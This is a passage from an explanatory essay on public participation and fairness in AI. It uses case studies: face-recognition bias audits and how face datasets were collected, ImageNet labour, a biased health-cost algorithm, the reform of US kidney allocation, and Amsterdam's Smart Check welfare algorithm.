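Others doubt that more participation is the right way to make AI fairer. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes calls to involve more people in more decisions about AI. As Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) explain in *Beyond Participatory AI*, one of Himmelreich's main arguments is that participation takes money and time, and may lead to less well-informed decisions. Participation can be worth these drawbacks when an institution coerces people, affects their whole lives or draws them into a system of cooperation, as a state does. According to Himmelreich, AI does none of these things by itself. A court that adopts sentencing software, for example, already had the power to imprison people.

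Himmelreich adds that new forms of participation would duplicate existing governance. Other objections directly concern equity: participation uses so many resources that it creates injustices, the public has its own moral blind spots, and participation is the wrong response to the injustices that prompt people to demand it. Lin explains that Himmelreich is mainly considering elections and voting, where a majority can outvote a marginalised group. Himmelreich would prefer to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

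Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people can no longer opt out of AI because medicine, finance and the courts depend on it, which they call a broad form of coercion. This gives only limited support for participation, because people can't easily opt out of electricity either, and a regulator may protect them better than asking everyone to help run the grid. Their stronger reply is to Himmelreich's claim that AI's pervasive effects come from the society around it. They point out that developers also make choices with social consequences, such as how a system defines fairness. An appeal court may be able to overturn a sentence without ever examining such a choice, which a software supplier made years earlier.

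Lin objects that Himmelreich considers only one way of making AI more democratic. Another is the citizens' jury, in which a small group of randomly selected people learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. In 2019 Britain's National Institute for Health Research convened two juries on how to balance an AI system's accuracy against how well people can understand its decisions. A jury takes up the time of far fewer people than mass participation does, and its members can change their minds before reaching a conclusion. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) respond to eight common sceptical arguments. They regard these arguments as misconceptions but accept that democratising AI may have drawbacks.

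The two sides disagree less than Himmelreich's title suggests. Maas and Moreno Inglés want representative groups to take part, not everybody, and they note that Himmelreich supports public deliberation. Birhane and colleagues also think that participation organised by companies cannot replace democratic institutions, because participants in a company's workshop lack the rights that citizens have against a government.

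Himmelreich's doubts about equity are most damaging to the view that participation matters only for its results. Someone who holds that view should prefer an expert agency if it can make a system fairer at lower cost. Wielinga and Buijsman can answer that people deserve a hearing even when it changes nothing. That answer is consistent, but anyone who relies on it has to justify the cost of participation without promising a fairer system.

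### When a few people benefit

Participation can also strengthen people who already have power. In elite capture, the richer or better-connected members of a community take most of the benefits or influence that were meant for everyone. Researchers in international development have long studied such problems, and Birhane and colleagues cite Mansuri and Rao's World Bank review, *Localizing Development: Does Participation Work?* (2012), among works on the limits of participation.

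Birhane and colleagues describe a related danger in British colonial rule in the 1920s. Officials governed through local chiefs, using the chiefs' authority to enforce colonial rules. This gave the impression that local people took part in government, which made colonial power look more legitimate. The colonial government co-opted local leaders, whereas in elite capture local leaders exploit a project for themselves. In both cases, an outsider who saw local leaders taking part could wrongly conclude that the whole community had a say.

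AI developers take a similar risk when they ask a few organisations to speak for "the community", a word that Birhane and colleagues say can hide differences in power. Uneven attendance is a warning sign of capture, as in Grand Rapids's latest plan, where people with no more than a high-school diploma were heavily under-represented. Proving capture, however, would require evidence that the people who attended gained at the expense of those who didn't.

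Lin cites research suggesting that trained moderators can limit the effect of unequal power in small groups of randomly selected citizens. Existing institutions are vulnerable to unequal power too, and Lin cites research that found US policy more responsive to industry and the highest earners than to the working and middle classes. This weakens Himmelreich's case for relying on government, since a regulator can also end up serving a few people.

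### Separate ideas that may be connected in practice

Participation and equity can be different things and still tend to occur together, as exercise and good health do. One unfair system produced by a well-run participatory process is enough to show that participation doesn't guarantee equity, but not that it makes no difference. To find out whether it does, researchers would need to compare similar systems developed with and without participation, and measure how each affected different groups.

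Data & Society's *Democratizing AI* says evidence from several fields indicates that public participation "when done right" helps to prevent harm, either by improving a project or by leading officials to reject it. But if people judge whether participation was done right by whether the result was good, the claim can never be proved false. Researchers could test it by specifying the features of good participation in advance, such as a binding vote or paid attendance, and then checking whether projects with those features cause less harm.

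There is more direct evidence that participation affects how fair people think a decision is, although, as in Grand Rapids, their satisfaction doesn't show that the decision is equitable. Wielinga and Buijsman describe studies going back to the 1970s in which people were more satisfied with a result if they thought the process was fair, even when the result went against them. In a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues, groups used an algorithm to divide goods among their members. People thought it was fairer when they could try out other divisions, discuss them and change the result, although 80 per cent of the groups kept the algorithm's division. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not have this effect.

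Wielinga and Buijsman interpret this as a sign that people value being heard, but they acknowledge that participants may instead have learned, by trying the alternatives, that the algorithm's division was the best available. They also cite Martin and Waldman (2022), who found that people rejected algorithmic decisions made on arbitrary or immoral grounds even when the outcome was positive.

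## Faces and labels: people included in datasets without a say

A person can be in a dataset without knowing that it exists. In 2018, an audit found that commercial face-analysis software made most of its mistakes on women with darker skin. Technology companies then sought more varied faces, and some collected them from people who had little idea what they were giving.

### The Gender Shades audit

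In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guesses from a photograph whether someone is male or female. Existing test sets were a poor guide to how well the software worked on different people, because lighter-skinned people made up 80 per cent of one and 86 per cent of another. So they built their own from official photographs of 1,270 parliamentarians in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries with many women in parliament and with populations at opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a six-point scale that the researchers split into lighter and darker halves.

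The table gives the percentage of faces that each company's software misclassified in 2017. The last column comes from *Actionable Auditing*, a follow-up audit by Raji and Buolamwini (2019).

| Company | Lighter men | Lighter women | Darker men | Darker women | Darker women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0 | 1.7 | 6.0 | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 0.8 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 34.5 | 4.1 |
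| IBM | 0.3 | 7.1 | 12.0 | 34.7 | 17.0 |

Overall accuracy was between 88 and 94 per cent, so a company that published only its overall figure could have made its product look ready for everyone. The gap also appeared among South African parliamentarians alone, whose photographs were sharp and consistent, so poorer photographs from some African parliaments can't fully explain it. In the South African group, Microsoft's software misclassified only darker-skinned women.

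All three companies released new versions within seven months of the audit's publication. In August 2018, Amazon misclassified 31 per cent of darker-skinned women and Kairos 22.5 per cent; the first audit hadn't covered either company. Raji and Buolamwini take the contrast as evidence that naming companies publicly makes them act. That is plausible, but nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too.

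The audit depended on the faces of parliamentarians, who took no part in it. The software changed because of the researchers and the publicity. Buolamwini and Gebru say accountability should also include consent and redress, which their study doesn't address. This omission matters little for politicians' official portraits, but much more for photographs of private people.

### Face recognition in 2025 and 2026

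Those figures are now out of date, and they concern guessing a person's sex. Face recognition is a different task, which is to decide whether two photographs show the same person. It can falsely match two different people or miss a true match. Operators set a threshold for how similar two faces must be to count as a match, and raising it produces fewer false matches but more missed ones.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests hundreds of face recognition systems, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* summarises the results. The best-performing system in March 2025 falsely matched Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 about once in 15,000 comparisons, and West African women over 65 about once in 50. Across the top ten systems, the false-match rate for West Africans was on average 23 times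 the rate for Eastern Europeans.

Estimates for narrow groups are noisy, and photographs from different countries may differ in lighting, cameras and labelling errors. The chief scientist of a leading face recognition company told the federation that the difference between racial groups in practice was only about 1.5-fold. The company has an interest in a low figure, but NIST's most extreme ratios don't necessarily apply to every real setting either.

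British tests show how much the gap depends on the product and its settings. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) examined the software that police use to search the Police National Database. The laboratory ran searches for people who weren't in its test database, so any match was false. At one threshold, 0.04 per cent of searches for white people produced a false match, compared with 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. The rate was 9.9 per cent for Black women and 0.4 per cent for Black men. A stricter threshold eliminated false matches in the test but lowered the share of searches that found the right person from 99 to 92 per cent.

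That software was also old. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the maker's updates between 2018 and 2024 cut false matches for its worst-affected group from 1.9 to 0.5 per cent. The planned replacement, from another company, made no errors for any group across a range of thresholds in the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). The test photographs were generally good, so the result doesn't show that it would do equally well on blurred security footage.

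Being in the UK police's facial recognition database gives people no say over how the police search it, including which settings they use. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully pressed to use a system they knew was biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The database holds about 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

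### Where companies found more faces

According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false matches can result from a group being under-represented in a system's training data. Collecting more faces from that group is an obvious remedy. In January 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a dataset of about a million photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr, to help researchers make face recognition fairer.

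The photographs carried Creative Commons licences, which let other people reuse them. But the photographer grants such a licence, and the person in the picture may never have heard of it. NBC News reported that March that IBM hadn't told the people pictured that it was using their faces. These people had agreed at most to have their photograph taken, and they received nothing. IBM offered to remove photographs on request, but people first had to find out they were in the dataset.

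In October 2019 the New York Daily News reported that contractors collecting face scans for Google's Pixel 4 phone had sought out homeless people in Atlanta, as part of an effort to scan more people with darker skin. Workers said their managers had encouraged them to rush people through the consent form and describe the task as a game. People received gift cards worth about five dollars. Google suspended the collection. It said it wanted the phone's face unlock feature to work for people of all skin tones and that deceiving volunteers would break its rules.

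If the workers' accounts are right, people in Atlanta knew they were trying out a phone but may not have known they were supplying training data, so their signatures are weak evidence of informed consent. They had no say over what Google built, and a better face unlock feature mainly benefits people who can afford the phone.

Researchers can recruit people more openly. For its tests, the National Physical Laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets, all of whom had given informed consent. But it searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs of some 116,000 other people, and it does not report that these people consented. The volunteers had agreed only to supply photographs, not to help decide how the police would use the technology.

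### Whether being recognised is a benefit

Making face recognition errors more equal across groups does not necessarily benefit every group. Better recognition helps someone with dark skin who wants to unlock a phone, but Uyghurs in China, whose government uses face recognition to monitor them, may be safer if it works badly. Whether the technology helps or harms people depends on who uses it. The Federation of American Scientists gives the example of police in New Delhi, who have used it to identify almost 3,000 missing children.

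Anna Lauren Hoffmann's *Terms of Inclusion* (2021) criticises the assumption that including people in data and technology repairs the harm done to them. Hoffmann argues that inclusion can leave existing hierarchies in place and make the organisations responsible look benevolent. For example, a company criticised for misidentifying Black people can collect more images of Black faces and present the result as justice, without asking whether Black people want its customers to identify them.

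This argument is strongest where people object to a system's purpose. It is weaker for software that detects skin cancer, because patients of every skin colour want an accurate diagnosis. Leaving people out of the dataset could lead to deaths, and Buolamwini and Gebru note that nobody can check accuracy for different skin types without suitable data.

Software that is equally accurate for every ethnic group can still burden some groups more than others when police use it. Suppose it makes one false match in every thousand scans for each group, but police scan members of one group four times as often per head. Members of that group will then face four times as many false matches per head, and four times as many interruptions from correct scans.

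Something similar seems to have happened in South Wales, where officers photograph people with a phone and check their faces against police databases. *Operational testing of facial recognition technology* reports an earlier test for the South Wales and London forces, which found no difference in performance between demographic groups for this kind of scan. In 2025, however, 24 per cent of the people South Wales officers chose to scan were from ethnic minorities, compared with about 7 per cent of the population and 11 per cent of people arrested, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. Officers scanned only 271 people, and the totals don't show how many scans were justified, but better software could not correct the imbalance in whom they chose.

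The National Physical Laboratory modelled the same effect for database searches. It kept the software and threshold constant and varied whose faces the police searched for. When the mix of faces matched the census, Black men made up 5 per cent of the people whom the software wrongly ranked as the best match. When the mix matched arrests, they made up 16 per cent. The laboratory concluded that the choice of faces can affect fairness more than bias in the algorithm. It calls the replacement software "equitable" based only on the algorithm's results, so police could still use it inequitably.

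### The case for accurate systems

Accurate systems also prevent wrongful matches, so the people whom current systems misidentify most have the most to gain from them. By March 2026, at least nine wrongful arrests after face recognition errors had been documented in the United States, mostly of Black people, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit. The federation also notes that the software is often more accurate than people at comparing faces, so police would still make mistakes without it.

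This is a good argument for improving any system that police will use anyway. But accuracy alone wouldn't have prevented all of these arrests. The photograph in Gatlin's case was grainy and showed a hooded, partly hidden face, and police arrested him without corroborating evidence. Police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although footage showed that the suspect wasn't pregnant. British inspectors found in November 2026 that some investigators didn't know a match was only a lead that needed further checks, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

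More accurate software may also encourage police to run more searches, which could increase the total number of false matches even as the error rate falls. Limits on when and on whom police may use it therefore also matter. The British Home Office promised new safeguards and an independent watchdog in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

### The workers who checked ImageNet

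People can also contribute to AI development through their labour. ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million labelled photographs that researchers used for years to train and compare image-recognition systems. According to Birhane and colleagues, its creators employed more than 49,000 people in 167 countries to filter and check the images through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

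These workers were more active than the people in Diversity in Faces. They knew they were doing a job, were paid, and made judgements that determined which pictures stayed in the dataset. But the researchers had already taken the categories from WordNet, a database of English words, and the workers only checked pictures against them. They influenced the data but had no say in the project, an arrangement Sloane and colleagues call participation as work. Researchers and companies could build careers and products on the finished dataset, while the workers' pay ended with the task. Birhane and colleagues add that publications often fail to mention such workers, and that the usual protections for research participants often don't cover them.

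The number of countries involved in ImageNet can be a misleading measure of global inclusion. In *The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development*, Chan, Okolo and colleagues (2021) argue that Western institutions may hire workers or open laboratories abroad while keeping the power to direct AI development and the largest share of its profits. Since wealth helps its owners acquire more, including more people on these terms could widen inequality. They call for a redistribution of power, including opportunities for people in poorer countries to lead AI development.

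A worker may reasonably value the income more than a vote on image categories, and paid work can leave someone better off without giving them any control. Chan and colleagues' warning about growing inequality is a prediction that the number of workers or countries can't confirm or refute. Testing it would require evidence about pay, ownership and who moves into better jobs. Some language communities have also sought ownership by keeping control of their own recordings.

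Mechanical Turk workers have found some leverage outside the projects that hire them. Birhane and colleagues cite Turkopticon, a tool workers use to assess employers and support one another. A bad reputation there may drive workers away from an employer, but it doesn't give them a share in the dataset or a vote on its use.

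## Two health algorithms made fairer, with and without public involvement

Patients also supply data to systems they have never heard of, and some of those systems help determine what care they get. Two American examples help test whether such a system can become fairer without participation. Researchers found and reduced racial bias in one without involving any patients. The other determines who is offered a donated kidney, and patients, doctors and officials argued over it for about ten years.

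### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex health needs extra attention from nurses and easier access to appointments. Places are expensive, so many organisations use commercial software to choose patients. The industry estimates that such software scores about 200 million people a year.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital. The study compared the product's scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put patients forward for its programme if their scores were in the top 3 per cent. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker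 to get the same score.

The software was biased because of what it predicted, even though it did not use race. The programme was for people with the greatest health needs, but the manufacturer had trained the software to predict how much each patient would cost the following year. Sick people usually cost more, but among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average. All the patients had insurance, so a lack of it can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other reasons, including trouble getting to appointments or taking time off work, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors.

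Suppose two patients each have four chronic illnesses. One sees a doctor whenever necessary, and each illness costs $2,500 a year to treat, or $10,000 in total. The other often can't get time off work to see one, so each illness costs $2,000, or $8,000 in total. A programme that accepts everyone with a predicted cost of at least $10,000 will take the first patient and reject the second, who would need a fifth illness to qualify, even though both predictions are accurate. Checking how accurately the real software predicted cost would also have missed the problem, because Black and white patients with the same score did go on to cost roughly the same.

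The researchers then trained three versions of their own on the same patients, changing only what each version predicted. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients each version scored highest.

| What the software predicted | Black patients in the group (%) | Group's share of all costs (%) | Group's share of all active chronic conditions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1 | 16.5 | 10.5 |
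| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0 | 14.2 | 13.0 |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7 | 12.1 | 14.8 |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients, from 14.1 to 26.7 per cent, and found more of the illness, but it missed some of the most expensive patients. The paper's better-known estimate, that removing the bias would raise the proportion from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, comes from a simulation. The researchers kept replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. Real software has to predict who will be ill, so the smaller increase is a better guide to what a new target could achieve.

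The hospital asked doctors to consider everyone with a score in roughly the top half, which gave them a chance to correct the scores, but the doctors' decisions made little difference. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3 per cent in a simulation that ignored race and chose at random among patients with similar scores.

### A correction without patients

The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The company repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried having the algorithm predict a combination of health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

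Obermeyer and colleagues describe no role for patients in finding the bias or choosing the new target. Obermeyer later said that nobody had caught the problem, including the manufacturer, the hospitals, the doctors and the patients, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms*. Patients could hardly have caught it, because the bias becomes visible only when someone compares the scores and health of thousands of people. The study named neither the product nor its developer, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, so even after publication patients couldn't easily find out whether the software had scored them.

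Experts can therefore make a score fairer without participation, but it is less certain that anyone got fairer care as a result. The 84 per cent reduction was measured on the manufacturer's records, and when the paper came out the researchers still hoped to include the improvements in a future version. Corrections that work on past records can also fail in use, as Amsterdam found with a welfare algorithm.

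The experts' choice of target was also only partly technical. The programme existed partly to save money, and the researchers and the company themselves chose to compromise between health and cost by combining them in the target. Patients might have wanted the software to ignore cost. In January 2026 the civil rights organisation NAACP called for communities to have a veto over AI in healthcare, according to Digital Health Insights' *NAACP releases blueprint to tackle bias in healthcare AI* (2026). A veto would have let patients reject the software, but they would still have needed someone with access to the data to tell them what was wrong with it.

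### Who should get a kidney?

More than 100,000 Americans are waiting for a kidney, and a national algorithm coordinates about 15,000 transplants a year. Each time a deceased donor's kidney becomes available, the algorithm ranks the patients who could receive it. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which Congress provided for in 1984, sets the rules. In *Voices in the Code* (2022), David Robinson, who studies how governments use software, describes how those rules were revised.

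Lay people had made similar decisions before. In the early 1960s a Seattle doctor had only four dialysis machines, which clean the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. He asked a committee of local residents, including a minister, a housewife and a banker, to choose among the medically suitable patients. They reportedly favoured men with families and good incomes, and the committee closed after a public outcry. Its members had as much control over the decision as Arnstein called for, but they still seem to have treated other patients unfairly.

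The OPTN gives patients a smaller but more permanent role. Patients, donors and their families must hold at least a quarter of the seats on the board that approves the algorithm, as Robinson explained in a talk for Data & Society. They share the decision, although the other members can outvote them.

By 2003 the rules were wasting kidneys, because some older patients received kidneys from young donors that would probably outlive them, while some younger patients received kidneys from old donors and later needed another transplant. The OPTN's first idea was to give each kidney to whoever would gain the most years of life from it. If a transplant would give a 30-year-old fifteen more years and a 65-year-old five, the 30-year-old would get the kidney, even if the older patient had waited much longer. According to Robinson, this appealed to doctors who thought that a year of life was equally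 valuable no matter who lived it.

Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer from Los Angeles, objected to the proposal at a public meeting in Dallas in February 2007. Grawe had an inherited disease that slowly destroys the kidneys. Grawe argued that patients who looked after themselves could delay kidney failure for years, and that the proposal would then penalise them for no longer being young. Grawe's daughters had inherited the disease and would face the same penalty.

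In a simulation, the share of transplants going to people in their twenties tripled, while the share going to people over 50 fell by about half. Robinson gives another objection in the Russell Sage Foundation's *RSF Author David G. Robinson Discusses His New Book*. Maximising years of life favours patients with few other illnesses, so it penalises people who had poor medical care in the past. Black Americans, whose rate of kidney failure is three or four times that of white Americans, would have been especially vulnerable.

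The OPTN dropped the idea. Its next proposal would have given the best 20 per cent of kidneys to the youngest and healthiest patients, and usually matched the rest to patients close to the donor's age. Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020) reports that the federal government objected that this would break the Age Discrimination Act. The rule that took effect in December 2014 kept the special treatment of the best kidneys but allocated most of the others mainly by waiting time.

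### Whose comments changed the rule?

Robinson says the OPTN abandoned the first proposal after Grawe's appeal, but also that the committees rejected it because the simulation made its effect on age so clear. Both explanations can be true, since a simulation can show that older patients will get fewer kidneys but not that this is unfair. Robinson's account doesn't establish whether the committees would have reached the same view without Grawe. The outcome of the second proposal is easier to explain, because the government's legal objection gave the OPTN little choice.

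Most of the people involved knew transplantation well. Hundreds attended the Dallas meeting, including surgeons, nurses, social workers, transplant recipients and living donors. Grawe, the first speaker that day without a medical degree or a doctorate, spoke just after lunch. The process included patients, advocates and public officials as well as doctors and data scientists, and the Russell Sage Foundation, which published Robinson's book, calls it "relatively inclusive". But Robinson points out that a patient who can attend a meeting on a Tuesday evening probably has better access to care than most.

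Professional staff could also bring experience that the patients at a meeting might lack. Before this reform, the rules gave more weight to matching certain proteins in the donor and the patient. These proteins vary somewhat with race, and most donors were white, so close matching put Black patients at a disadvantage. Robinson says many of the transplant doctors who pushed to give matching less weight were African American.

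### What the 2014 rule did and what it missed

The new rule also counted waiting time from the day a patient began dialysis, if that was earlier than the day a hospital added them to the list, which was the previous starting point. If two people began dialysis on the same day, but one joined the list immediately and the other three years later, the new rule gave them the same waiting time, whereas the old rule put the second person three years behind.

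Robinson reports that the racial gap in patients' monthly chance of a transplant "greatly narrowed" after 2014, and links this to the new definition of waiting time. But the main public argument had been about how to weigh years of life against equal chances, and Robinson treats the new definition as a separate change. We therefore can't conclude that the public argument produced the clearest improvement in equity. Robinson's talk gives no measured effect on different age groups, so we can't tell from it whether the older patients who objected kept the share of kidneys they wanted to protect.

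The ten years of debate also almost entirely left out geography, even though median waits in some groups of states were more than twice as long as in others. Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who needed a lung, sued in November 2017 because a lung from nearby New Jersey could go to a patient farther away in that state's zone. Within days, according to Robinson, the courts forced the OPTN to replace its zones with circles around donor hospitals. Formica (2025), a former OPTN president, told Congress about serving on a committee set up to carry out a government order to remove the old zones from organ allocation.

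The debate could do little for people who never reached the waiting list, because even a perfectly fair ranking can't help someone whom no hospital has listed. Regulators judge hospitals by how well their transplants turn out, so hospitals have a reason to avoid patients who live alone or can't easily get to check-ups.

### Removing race from the kidney formula

A separate formula was delaying many Black patients before the allocation algorithm could rank them. Doctors estimate kidney function from the amount of creatinine, a waste product, in the blood. From 1999, a widely used version of the formula raised the estimate for Black patients. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026), this adjustment relied on studies with few Black patients and a false theory about racial differences in creatinine. David Jones, a Harvard professor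 quoted in The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025), says the formula's designers meant well by Black patients but didn't check carefully enough how such tools worked in practice.

Patients who are not yet on dialysis can start accumulating waiting time for a kidney transplant once their estimated kidney function falls to 20 millilitres per minute. If a Black patient's estimate were 19 without the racial adjustment and 22 with it, the adjustment would keep the patient from accumulating waiting time until their kidneys got worse.

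Experts led the campaign to change the formula. The National Kidney Foundation's *Reassessing Inclusion of Race in Diagnosing Kidney Diseases* (2021), a joint statement with the American Society of Nephrology, credits medical students and junior doctors with leading it. The two organisations set up a task force, which recommended a formula without race in September 2021. The American Society of Nephrology (2021) says that hundreds of patients, relatives, medical students and others contributed to the task force's report, and ACP Internist's *NKF-ASN task force issues final report on use of race* (2021) lists patients' oral testimony among the evidence. The task force therefore consulted patients but made the recommendation itself.

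In July 2022 the OPTN made the change compulsory for transplants by banning formulas that included race. The ban helped future patients but did nothing for people who had already lost time, so in December the OPTN's board voted unanimously to require hospitals to correct the waiting times of affected Black patients, according to HRSA's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*. The draft issued for public comment had only encouraged hospitals to take part. Comments may have persuaded the board to go further, but the difference between the draft and the final rule doesn't establish that.

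According to SRTR (2024), the registry that analyses transplant data, a hospital correcting a patient's waiting time has to find an old test result that was above 20 with the racial adjustment but would have been 20 or below without it. The waiting time then starts from the date of that test. Good Morning America reported that Jazmin Evans, whose wait had officially begun in April 2019, learned that it should have started in 2015.

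Citing a study of 181,314 transplant candidates, HealthDay (2026) reports that hospitals corrected 21,119 waiting times between January 2023 and June 2025. Half of the patients with corrected times gained at least 1.7 years of waiting time. When the policy began, the transplant rate among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings, then declined slowly, at the same pace as everyone else's. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that 7,484 of the patients with corrected times had received a kidney by the end of the study.

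The study found no significant change in the transplant rate for other patients. Moving one person up a list moves somebody else down, but the overall transplant rate was rising during the same period, which may have hidden a small loss to others. The comparison between groups is still fairly good evidence that the policy helped Black patients, because a change that affected all transplants would probably have raised both groups' rates.

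The OPTN (2024) also found that, two years after the ban on race-based formulas, Black candidates had a better chance of a transplant. Fewer of them died while waiting, but deaths also fell in other groups, so the new formula may not have caused the decline.

The correction gave extra time to fewer than one in three Black candidates. Some of the others may never have qualified, but some lacked the necessary records. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* found that, of one hospital's 274 eligible Black patients, 109 gained time and 104 had no suitable laboratory results. People whose kidney disease goes undiagnosed until they need emergency dialysis are unlikely to have earlier tests, so a policy meant to repair unequal treatment can miss those who had the least care. In June 2025 the OPTN approved stricter requirements for making corrections, and the requirements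 took effect that September (*Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*, 2025).

### Agreement about what is fair

Obermeyer and colleagues could work without involving patients partly because few people would defend giving extra care to the healthier of two patients. Once they chose equal treatment for equally sick people as their standard, they could measure the bias and reduce it. Similarly, hardly anyone thinks a patient should wait longer because the kidney formula produced a mistaken estimate. In both cases, equity depended mostly on someone finding the error and having the power to correct it.

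Allocating a kidney can mean choosing between the person who would gain the most years of life and the person who has waited longest. That choice is closer to the political questions that Wong thinks people should settle democratically. The public debate helped rule out maximising years of life as the sole aim, and so influenced which meaning of equity the algorithm used.

Neither case shows that participation was necessary. A committee of doctors might have rejected the first kidney proposal after seeing the simulation, and the government would probably have objected to explicit age-matching whatever patients said. The cases also don't show how often experts notice unfairness without prompting. The racial adjustment stayed in use for more than twenty years, even though many doctors who used it cared for Black patients every day.

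The kidney network also had an unusual reason to listen to the public. Selling organs is illegal, so the system depends on people's willingness to donate, and Robinson thinks this makes public confidence essential. A company that sells risk scores to hospitals doesn't depend in the same way on the goodwill of the patients it scores.

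## Amsterdam's welfare algorithm: consulted people who objected

People who apply for welfare have little leverage over the office that pays it, because they need the money and can't withhold the data it asks for. In Amsterdam, though, an official body called the Participation Council spoke for them. In 2022 the council told the city to abandon Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch), an algorithm for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The city changed the algorithm, tried it on real applicants in 2023, and then dropped it.

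### What Smart Check was for

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for mistakes and passes doubtful ones to investigators. The investigators can ask for bank records, summon the applicant to city hall and sometimes visit their home unannounced. An investigation may also delay payments. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

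The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of them, and avoid bias. It also hoped to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection, since people must repay any excess welfare they receive. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes preventing such debts as the main aim, ahead of catching fraudsters.

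Amsterdam had good reason to be careful. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

The city chose an explainable boosting machine for Smart Check. This type of model adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic, so staff can see what raised a person's score. The model used 15 characteristics, including earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. It did not use gender or nationality, or postcodes, which can indirectly reveal ethnicity. It flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

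Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes two problems with the roughly 3,400 past investigations used to train the model. First, staff had decided which cases were "investigation-worthy", and the city admitted that this label was open to interpretation. Second, more than half of the training cases had the label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people.

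The city adopted many safeguards. It tested Smart Check for bias and assessed its effects on privacy and human rights. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. According to *Researchworthiness*, the system's public entry in the Algorithm Register, one employee would check whether a flag was justified, a second would investigate, and a third would decide on the application.

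### What the Participation Council said

The Participation Council had up to 15 members, who were welfare recipients, advocates and representatives of interest groups. It could advise the city even when officials hadn't asked. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the Smart Check team gave the Council a detailed presentation in late 2021 on the algorithm's purpose, data and variables, the bias analysis, and how staff would work with the algorithm. Members asked questions and later deliberated among themselves. By then the city had been working on Smart Check for two years, so it was asking for advice on a solution it had already chosen.

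Two more meetings failed to persuade them. "We distrusted it from the start," said Anke van der Vliet, a member who had campaigned for welfare recipients since the 1970s. In March 2022 the Council formally advised that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued".

The Council gave three reasons. The model's variables included year of birth, and the Council considered it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of fraud. It also thought using personal data was disproportionate, because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. Finally, it objected that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

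The second objection is, in effect, that the city would score 97 honest people to find three dishonest ones. The city could reply that caseworkers already read every application, so Smart Check wouldn't increase the number of people screened. The disagreement would then be about whether a statistical score intrudes on people more than a caseworker's judgement does, which a bias test can't settle.

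The developers removed age and other variables that might introduce bias, and took more care to show that they were using personal data responsibly. But they kept building Smart Check, and the Council stopped engaging. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the whole Council would never have supported it because there was "too much emotion" and members feared another scandal. Members may well have been afraid, but their objections were specific enough that the developers acted on one.

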